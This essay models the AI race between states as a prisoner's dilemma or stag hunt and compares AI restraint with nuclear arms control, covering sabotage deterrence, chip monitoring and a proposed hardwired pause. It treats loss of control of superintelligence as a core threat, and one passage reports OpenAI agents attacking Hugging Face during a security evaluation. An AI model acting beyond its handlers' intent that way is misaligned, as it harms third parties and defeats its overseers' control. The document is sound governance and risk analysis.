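Building is always the better choice in the arms race, but in the suicide race it is always worse, so a rival's programme gives neither side a reason to start its own. With a 50% chance of destruction, each side wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. Grace says she made these numbers up, but they are enough to show that a race for a dangerous technology needn't be a prisoner's dilemma.

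In a Time article, she compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. But one person reasons that someone else, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first because Bob would be clumsier.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers the common objection that the companies are obviously racing by distinguishing what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. Because nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to pull harder.

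I think this is right, and it also matters for predicting what rivals will do. Better evidence might change the mind of a rival that races because it has misjudged the danger, but it won't help if racing really is the rival's best move. A government also has to plan for a rival that is racing by mistake, because that rival can still win.

### The threshold for holding back together

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how high the risk has to be. Let W be the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control. The loser gets −W, because the winner gains by taking from it. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control, and D, a negative number, the payoff to both sides if that happens. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out. One side's expected payoffs are:

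- neither builds = 0
- it alone builds = (1 − q)W + qD
- both build = qD
- it alone holds back = −(1 − q)W + qD

If the rival holds back, a side should do the same when 0 is more than (1 − q)W + qD. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, this means that q|D| must be more than (1 − q)W, which rearranges to:

- q > W / (W + |D|)

According to a post replying to the writer Hunter Ash, how high the risk of doom must be to give each side its own reason to stop depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if 99 times as bad, to 1%. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to build whatever the other does, and above it a stag hunt, in which each side does better to stop if the other stops too. Ash had claimed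 that agreeing not to build would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. That sounds reassuring, but it is true only when a side is certain that its rival will hold back. Let t be the chance that the rival does. With the payoffs above, holding back is better when:

- t > (1 − q)W / (q|D|)

With W = 1 and D = −9, a side that puts the risk at 12% needs to be 81% sure that its rival will stop before it stops too. At a risk of 20% it needs to be 44% sure, and at 40%, only 17%. Just above the threshold, a small doubt about the rival is therefore enough to restart the race. The required confidence also rises with how bad it is to lose. If a rival's victory would be as bad as doom, at −9, the side that puts the risk at 20% needs to be 80% sure instead of 44%.

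The post also argues that the people in charge already believe enough in the danger for an agreement to be possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. But which game they are in also depends on how bad they think doom is compared with how good winning is. If they think doom is only five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is about 17%, so a 10% risk falls below it. A commenter objected that the benefit of winning might even exceed the harm of doom, if the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. The same commenter thought this wouldn't matter in practice because real decision-makers don't make that kind of calculation, which is probably true of governments.

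The payoffs also assume that the loser's loss equals the winner's gain, so a well-controlled superintelligence adds nothing to the total. But most people who want to build one expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing is still worth -1. If the risk is below about 5%, both sides then prefer a race to mutual restraint, which is deadlock. From 5% to 18% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 18% in a stag hunt. The case for mutual restraint is therefore weaker if AI brings large benefits that the winner doesn't take from anyone.

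### If the rival builds anyway

Now suppose the rival is certain to build. A side gets qD if it builds too. If it holds back, it still gets qD, because the rival is just as likely to lose control, and it also takes an expected loss of (1 − q)W because the rival may succeed. So building is better at every level of risk below 100%. The post doesn't claim otherwise, since its argument supports an agreement to stop but not stopping alone.

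This follows from treating q as fixed. In the post's model, the chance of doom is the same whether one side races or both do, so a side that drops out doesn't make anyone safer. Let q₁ be the risk with one builder and q₂ the risk with two. Against a rival who builds, holding back is better when:

- q₂ > q₁ + (1 − q₁)W / |D|

If W = 1, D = −9 and the risk with one builder is 10%, holding back while the other side builds is worth −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8. Building as well is worth −9 × q₂, where q₂ is the risk with two builders. That is worse than −1.8 only if q₂ is above 20%, so holding back alone is better only if a second builder more than doubles the risk. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either risk.

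A second racer might double the risk by making the leader hurry, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, or by losing control of its own system after losing the race. The post rules out the second possibility by assuming that the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any later one. A reply under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, apparently by its author, accepts that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, once the risk is high enough. If each of two builders independently had a 10% chance of causing doom, the total risk would be 19%, just below the level needed to justify pausing alone in the example, so a little extra risk from haste would justify it.

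The answer is very sensitive to what happens to the loser. Keep the other numbers the same and change only the value of losing to a rival whose AI stays under control:

| Value of losing | A lone pause is better if two racers bring the risk above |
|---|---|
| 0 (no harm) | 15% |
| −1 | 20% |
| −3 | 32.5% |
| −5 | 49% |
| −9 (as bad as doom) | Never |

People who say a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction have ruled out holding back alone, however dangerous they think a race would be. I suspect much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint comes from how bad people think a rival's victory would be compared with extinction.

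A side that holds back may also be able to make its rival's AI safer. In an example Grace gives on the AI Impacts site, an AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is racing as fast as it can and would handle success slightly worse, with a 5% chance of spoiling it. A side that puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race, but half of its safety work helps the rival. In Grace's model, the side should still choose to put all its effort into safety.

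A simplified calculation shows why. If both sides race, about 86% of this side's victories turn out well and about 82% of the rival's, for an average of 84%. If this side works only on safety, the rival wins, but the chance of a bad outcome from the AI falls from 14% to 7%, and about 88% of cases turn out well. This result depends on the rival using the safety research and on its success being nearly as good as one's own. If a side saw no value in the rival's success, racing would give it a 43% chance of an outcome it wanted, and working only on safety would give it none.

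### Dangers that fall on the racing state

Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is only one of three dangers to a state that races. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and examine its other consequences.

The first danger is war. An AI that could disable other countries' nuclear forces would threaten their survival, so China or Russia might attack American data centres before the AI was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. A project that large would be hard to hide. Rivals would keep up with the United States if their spies could steal the AI, and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

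If AI can give one side a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Such an advantage requires very rapid improvement, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement would also leave developers little time to learn how to control systems far more capable than any they have tested.

Finally, whoever controlled the AI, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect its democracy from a foreign dictatorship could lose it at home.

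Loss of control harms everyone, whoever causes it, so a state can't escape it by dropping out of the race. But a coup or an attack on data centres would mostly harm the state that built the AI. These two dangers lower the value of winning, which gives a state a reason to hold back even if its rival carries on. If winning would be about as bad for the state as losing, it has no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman reach a weaker conclusion, that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will, so they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

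But in another example from the same paper, abstaining requires much more trust. Suppose the United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese domination as just as bad as loss of control. Building carries a 10% risk of disaster and abstaining a 20% risk, so a state that cares only about its survival will build. It would abstain only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build.

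The gap between 11% and 90% comes mostly from how dangerous racing is in each example. The second example counts only loss of control. If war and a coup each added an independent 10% risk, the total risk from building would be 27%, and the United States should hold back despite the 20% chance that China will build. So the argument depends much more on war and a coup, which are the hardest dangers to estimate, than on loss of control, the danger AI researchers usually discuss.

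### A pause that can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, which each choose to race or to pause. Four variables matter:

- **Capability gap:** how far the front-runner is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
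- **Cost of losing control (C):** how bad this is for both states, where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how much luck affects who wins.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15% for a state that races and wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, but the surveys did not measure it, so it is a judgement. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while typical estimates of the chance of human extinction are about 5%.

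Depending on the variables, the two states can be in one of four "worlds":

1. **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
2. **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
3. **Trust:** a stag hunt, in which either both pause or both race.
4. **Subversion:** the front-runner pauses because it is afraid of a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

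A state should pause if the cost C is above a threshold, which is higher when its rival races than when its rival pauses. The table shows these thresholds, calculated from the formulas, for a few cases.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
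| Front-runner, gap of 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states should each pause if each is sure the other will pause too and thinks that losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the other races, a state has to think that this ratio is nearly nine. When the gap between the states is 0.2, Subversion occurs if the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6.

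This seems to be the case for pausing alone that the earlier models lacked, since it holds even if a second racer adds no risk. But "pausing" here means building more slowly and with full precautions, not abstaining. In the paper's appendix, a state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with a 50% chance for each, and it is perfectly safe. If one pauses while the other races, the pausing state wins about 18% of the time.

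The case for pausing alone depends entirely on that 18%. If a state that pauses never builds, its rival wins for certain, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing carries the same 15% risk but gives the state an even chance of winning, so it is better however high C is, as in the forum post. The paper shows that a careful builder with some chance of coming first may do well to stay careful. That is useful for a country in the lead, but it is a weaker claim than the word "moratorium" suggests.

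The 15% figure also represents both the danger of racing and the speed a racer gains by accepting that danger. If we double it to 30%, the threshold for pausing while an equal rival races *rises* from 8.9 to about 21, because the racer now gets much further ahead. In reality, some dangerous shortcuts save a lot of time and others save very little, but the model can't represent that difference.

Roussel and colleagues also think that governments' estimates of C are rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to open letters, opinion polls, and two events from 2023, the Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's order on AI safety. These show growing concern, but they don't show that governments believe a catastrophe would be several times worse than victory would be good, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been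 peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither fact is a reason to doubt the algebra, which anyone can check.

### When racing is the better choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, gives the most general statement of when racing is better. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that takes less care over risk, and one of them is certain to build AGI.

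The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating while the rival keeps to the normal pace is better when:

- (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by what being first is worth. For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2, and the slower country's chance of being first is 25%. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the danger harms each country by less than 2, both accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while if the harm is greater than 2, the game is a stag hunt.

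If its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues say that their results would change if two accelerating countries caused more danger than one. In the example, a country whose rival accelerates should keep to the normal pace if its own acceleration would add more than 2 to the cost.

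They also extend the model over time. In each round there is a chance p that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries then earn smaller rewards from ordinary progress. Let G be the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Let R₁ be a country's interim reward if both keep to the normal pace, and R₂ its reward if it alone accelerates. If the countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, each will keep to the normal pace alongside the other when:

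- G × (1 − p) / p < R₁ − R₂

If G is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace has to yield at least 0.11 more in the meantime. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield at least 1 more. This ninefold increase in the required advantage makes restraint harder to sustain as AGI gets close, which is also when the danger is greatest.

I doubt that, before AGI arrives, the normal pace usually brings more benefits than accelerating, since a company or country that moves faster tends to get customers and useful products sooner. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, cooperation can last even when cheating brings a short-run gain, provided that AGI is far off and both do better at the normal pace than they would in a race. But each must be able to detect the other's acceleration, and the threat works only while enough time remains for the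 punishment to hurt.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the sides disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the risks. But experts disagree, so two governments advised by different experts could easily reach different estimates of q.

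Under the forum post's payoffs, with W = 1 and D = −9, the threshold is 10%. If country A puts the risk at 20% and country B puts it at 5%, B values building alone at 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That is more than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint, so B builds regardless of what A does. A would much prefer that neither built, but since B will, A expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from holding back, so it builds too. B's lower risk estimate therefore leads both countries to build, and good verification wouldn't prevent this, because B doesn't want an agreement.

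The problem gets worse with more builders. If five independent actors each have a 20% chance of judging the risk to be below the threshold, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. That actor is also likely to have underestimated the danger, because actors with the lowest estimates are more likely to have erred on the low side.

Two worried countries can also end up racing because neither knows the other is worried. Suppose A and B both put the risk at 20%, so each would hold back if it were at least 44% sure the other would too. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is an optimist who will build, it can be at most 40% sure that B will hold back, so it builds. B may reason the same way. Public statements of concern don't fully solve this, since a country that planned to race would also want its rival to believe that racing is suicidal. Evidence that both sides can check is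 more useful. For example, scientists in either country could repeat an experiment in which an AI system escapes its developers' control.

Research could also convince both countries that the risk had fallen from 20% to 5%. They would then move from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that had held without penalties would stop holding. If they were already racing, the expected result for each would improve from −1.8 to −0.45, but if they had been holding back, it would worsen from 0 to −0.45 because they would start racing. An agreement that rests only on fear of the technology may therefore need penalties by the time the technology seems nearly safe.

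## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold, and where does it fail?

People who want an agreement to hold back AI often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent, and their opponents reply that AI is too different from nuclear weapons. Several of the differences make it more dangerous to abstain alone but give rivals more reason to abstain together.

### Building it and firing it

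A state can build a nuclear weapon and never use it. Hunter Ash claims that this is impossible with superintelligence, because making it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that abstained would have nothing to fire back with if its rival succeeded. Ash concludes that nothing like mutually assured destruction could keep the peace.

The forum post that replies to Ash compares building superintelligence with *launching* nuclear weapons rather than with building them. Suppose each side has a second strike, and striking first would weaken the other's retaliation but not prevent it. The post gives these payoffs, with A's first:

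| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A does better to refrain too. If B strikes, A does better to strike, because it destroys some of the weapons aimed at it. This is a stag hunt, and A should refrain if it thinks the probability that B will refrain is greater than one-third.

Building superintelligence can have the same structure as the launching game, with the four outcomes ranked in the same order. In the post's payoffs for AI, winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the risk of losing control is 20%. A side then gets 0 if neither builds, −1 if only it builds, −1.8 if both build and −2.6 if only the other side builds.

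But the penalty for going first has a different cause in each case. A country that launches nuclear weapons gets −2 because its rival retaliates, which a disarmed rival couldn't do. A country that builds superintelligence alone gets −1 because its own AI may escape its control, which can happen even if the rival has none. So abstaining from AI, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, doesn't remove the rival's reason for caution. However, that danger restrains the rival only if the rival believes in it, and Ash is right that a rival who builds the AI and keeps control of it would face no retaliation in kind.

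Ash's claim that building is the same as firing is slightly exaggerated, since a company can train a model without releasing it. But unlike a stored warhead, an AI system acts while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* cites the attack as a case of AI agents doing what their handlers hadn't intended. A state can avoid nuclear war by not launching its missiles, but if AI can do serious harm during testing, restraint has to start before anyone trains the dangerous system.

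### Danger to the builder

A bomb in storage mostly threatens people other than its owner. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, which is the nuclear danger most like losing control of AI. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that it was extremely unlikely.

Arthur Compton feared a German bomb, but he later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. If the calculations had shown a large risk that a bomb would end humanity, the American and German governments would each have had a selfish reason to stop, even without a promise from the other.

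Before anyone tested a nuclear bomb, physicists could calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Once they had ruled this out, that danger to the builder was gone and an ordinary arms race remained. Nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and informed people disagree widely about the risk. The possible harm to the builder therefore strengthens the case for mutual restraint, but less reliably than a calculation confirming that harm would.

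An article from the Lowy Institute describes the United States and China as being in a "suicide region", where both know AI is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. It argues that each country is rational to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

Sharing a risk with a rival doesn't give a country reason to ignore it, because a country that loses its whole population loses just as much if everyone else dies too. Ignoring the risk makes sense only if the rival will build anyway and a second builder adds little danger. The article treats the bad outcome of a stag hunt, in which each side builds because it expects the other to, as the only possible one.

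### Useful at every step

Nuclear weapons are expensive and have almost no civilian uses. Both superpowers tried using nuclear explosions for excavation but eventually gave up. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that nuclear weapons make great powers more cautious, but expects AI to bring much wider benefits, such as better medical treatment and cleaner technology. AI also earns money long before anyone reaches superintelligence, so a country that stops developing it gives up that income as well as a possible weapon.

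The earlier threshold for mutual restraint left this out, because it valued a world where neither side builds at 0. Let b be what each side loses by going without further progress in AI. Holding back while the rival does the same is now worth −b, so it is better than building alone when:

- q > (W + b) / (W + |D|)

If the value of winning (W) is 1 and the value of doom (D) is −9, the risk of losing control (q) has to exceed 10% when b is 0, 15% when b is 0.5 and 20% when b is 1.

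A proposed pause on AI can preserve more of the technology's benefits by leaving useful applications alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests banning training runs above a certain size but letting people keep using existing systems, which it does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Countries would then lose only the improvements that new models would have brought.

The benefits also make it harder to show that AI as a whole is net harmful. Anyone who claims this must weigh medical discoveries and saved work against a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. The case against systems that nobody can reliably control is easier to make. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line by helping countries get nuclear power while forbidding most of them to build bombs. But a reactor and a bomb are different objects, while the next AI model is often both more dangerous and more useful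 than the last.

### What a small lead is worth

York thought that a five-month Soviet lead in the hydrogen bomb would have mattered little, since building an arsenal takes years. A similar lead in AI might matter more, because a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has and use the copies to speed up its research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. He thought this would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable, since each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

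Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, rather than at a single moment. People would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, so many advantages would take years to have an effect. If he is right, a country that falls a few months behind has time to respond, which makes restraint safer whether or not its rival joins in.

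A nuclear power that abstained from advanced AI would still have its nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. The abstaining country would then have a more powerful weapon in reserve, as the United States did after it gave up biological weapons. But a nuclear arsenal probably wouldn't deter economic domination or small cyberattacks, and most countries don't have one.

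In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong, so a government that mistakenly fears for its missiles could attack a rival's data centres. He therefore advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate what AI could do in war. He also notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, because doing so attracts investment.

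### Deterrence by sabotage

If superintelligence would be decisive, retaliating afterwards would be useless, but a rival might be able to stop the project before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, by secretly corrupting its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres. Because every state would know this, none would dare to seek a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

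Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't credible. They also see no obvious point at which to attack. And they argue that the threat might encourage states to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival noticed could prevent the attack.

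AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real attempt at superintelligence. Intelligence agencies catch 80% of real attempts, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would then be correct (0.04 out of 0.135), so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually start a war with a rival that was making no real attempt.

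*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who hasn't heard of it. Sabotage might also do too little damage to stop a project.

Mazarr's most important criticism is that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could wait because it could still retaliate after being attacked, but under MAIM waiting could be fatal. In Jervis's terms, offense would have the advantage.

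Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that superpowers would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival make its lead permanent, and that the right measures could turn these threats into a stable form of deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world in which nobody considers attacking. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. But their argument is a better reason to prepare for sabotage than to rely on it. Mueller notes that a secret attack may be hard to trace, and that one way to reassure a rival would be to leave one's own data centres exposed. Private companies own most American data centres and would have to agree to this.

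Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own harder to destroy, which might restore something like a second-strike capability. But he also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind, so his plan would make the race less likely to end in war but do little to slow it.

### What inspectors could count

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country has to build large plants to make either. Inspectors can measure the material that enters and leaves those plants, but they can't track software this way. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from far away.

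Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of them, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production. A factory that makes frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret.

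Under the plan in *The Closing Window*, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production to ensure that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research on making AI more capable or on training it across many small sites. Inspectors would find the research restrictions much harder to enforce than the chip controls.

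Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine them closely and could learn military and commercial secrets in the process. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about inspectors in the test-ban talks. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware or markings. This might help limit weapons, but it wouldn't reveal a civilian project to build superintelligence.

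Intrusive inspection has precedents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

### How long a cheater would need

The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing. A computing limit that covers every dangerous project now may miss some in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that chip tracking will become harder as smaller numbers of chips become significant, though it identifies no number at which tracking would fail completely.

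*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic about controlling clusters. Some proposals would limit how fast chips can exchange data, to prevent anyone from combining them for a large training run, but chips with such built-in limits don't exist yet. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the method is improving quickly.

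*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. They would declare their computing power and let inspectors count chips and check data centres. But chip production would continue, giving both countries more computing power each year, so a cheater could advance more quickly the longer the pause lasted.

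For example, suppose a secret project using a fixed share of a country's chips would at first need 12 months to gain a dangerous lead, and the other country would need four months to notice and respond. If the first country's computing power doubles every year and the project speeds up in proportion, a project started about 19 months into the pause would need only four months, and one started after three years would need six weeks. The agreement would become unsafe even though both countries had kept to it.

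*AI breakout time* borrows a concept from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. Negotiators could similarly design an AI agreement around how long a cheater would need to exceed the permitted level.

Unused chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that catches up after a pause because its computing power grew while it waited. In its scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk if it starts early but raises it if it starts after about month 13. Even the early pause could raise the total risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of development.

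### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they called a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an article in Mint. The plan has three main parts:

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
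2. Manufacturers make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Some would have a particular model built permanently into the circuits.
3. Governments register and monitor existing training-capable chips, then phase them out as the new ones replace them.

Scientists could still use chips capable of training AI for declared research in internationally governed centres. The researchers think such a pause could last ten years or more.

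The supply of chips that can train AI would shrink, so a secret project wouldn't automatically speed up, and there would be no large stock of unused chips when the pause ended. People could also keep using existing AI, so b, what they give up through restraint, would be lower than if they had to switch it off.

The proposal depends heavily on how many chips a cheater would need. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. It would be hard to divert that many chips for that long while pretending to use them for something else.

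This protection could erode during the pause. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten. If it halved every two years, the run would take about 3,100 chips after ten years. Progress might slow without chips to experiment on, and a cheater who wanted to go beyond Astra would need more chips than this. But ten years is a long time to rely on either, and the researchers accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

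Another weakness of the plan is that governments would have to find the great majority of existing chips. Fithian thinks this is possible because businesses keep records of such expensive equipment, especially for their taxes. Yet Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports an American official's claim that Kimi, a leading Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips that its developer had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If so, the developer got around American controls on the most closely watched chips in the world. A register that the Chinese government helped to enforce might work better, but this assumes that China would cooperate, which is what the register is supposed to check.

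The first few years would be the riskiest. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, and replacing the old chips would take longer. Until then, governments would have to check that chips aren't training anything, using tools that Fithian says are still being developed. Inspectors would also have to stay in the factories, since a plant that makes inference-only chips could probably return to an older design.

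Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also admit that leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement, and that companies whose models everyone kept using could become monopolists. Most importantly, the plan assumes a stag hunt, in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing. The plan tries to provide that confidence, but this won't help if either government thinks the danger is low.

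### Companies and copies

Governments own nuclear weapons and decide whether to build more. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that promises restraint has to impose it on firms that may have promised investors that they would move fast. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

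AI companies can't easily make their own arms control agreement. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow down. Smaller firms complain that a freeze would protect whoever is ahead. Similar complaints followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest never to build any.

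AI also spreads more easily than the bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union valuable designs, but the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. A thief who copies a finished AI model gets the whole product and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. But Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress.

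Because AI models are easy to copy, a ban is harder to maintain once a dangerous one exists. Before then, easy copying can strengthen the case for the leader to slow down alone, because a leader that stops also stops producing models for others to copy. The rival's chance of building (r0 in the decision rule) may therefore fall when the leader abstains, even if the rival has no wish to cooperate. How far it falls depends on how much followers rely on the leader, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate.

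Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect. It also argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop the spread. Still, there are far fewer nuclear powers today than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s. But a similar record might not be good enough for AI, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

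The table sets out how each feature changes the case for restraint, compared with nuclear weapons.

| Feature | Does the comparison hold? | Restraint by both sides | Abstaining alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession without use | Poorly, since AI can do harm during testing | Has to start earlier | Weaker, with no way to retaliate in kind |
| Danger to the builder | Only with the fear of igniting the atmosphere | Stronger, if both believe in the danger | Stronger only if a second builder adds much risk |
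| Civilian benefits | No | Weaker, but less so if existing AI stays in use | Weaker |
| Value of a small lead | Disputed | Weaker if a lead is decisive | Much weaker if a lead is decisive |
| Deterrence | Nuclear retaliation may survive; sabotage is a poor substitute | Uncertain | Safer for nuclear powers than for others |
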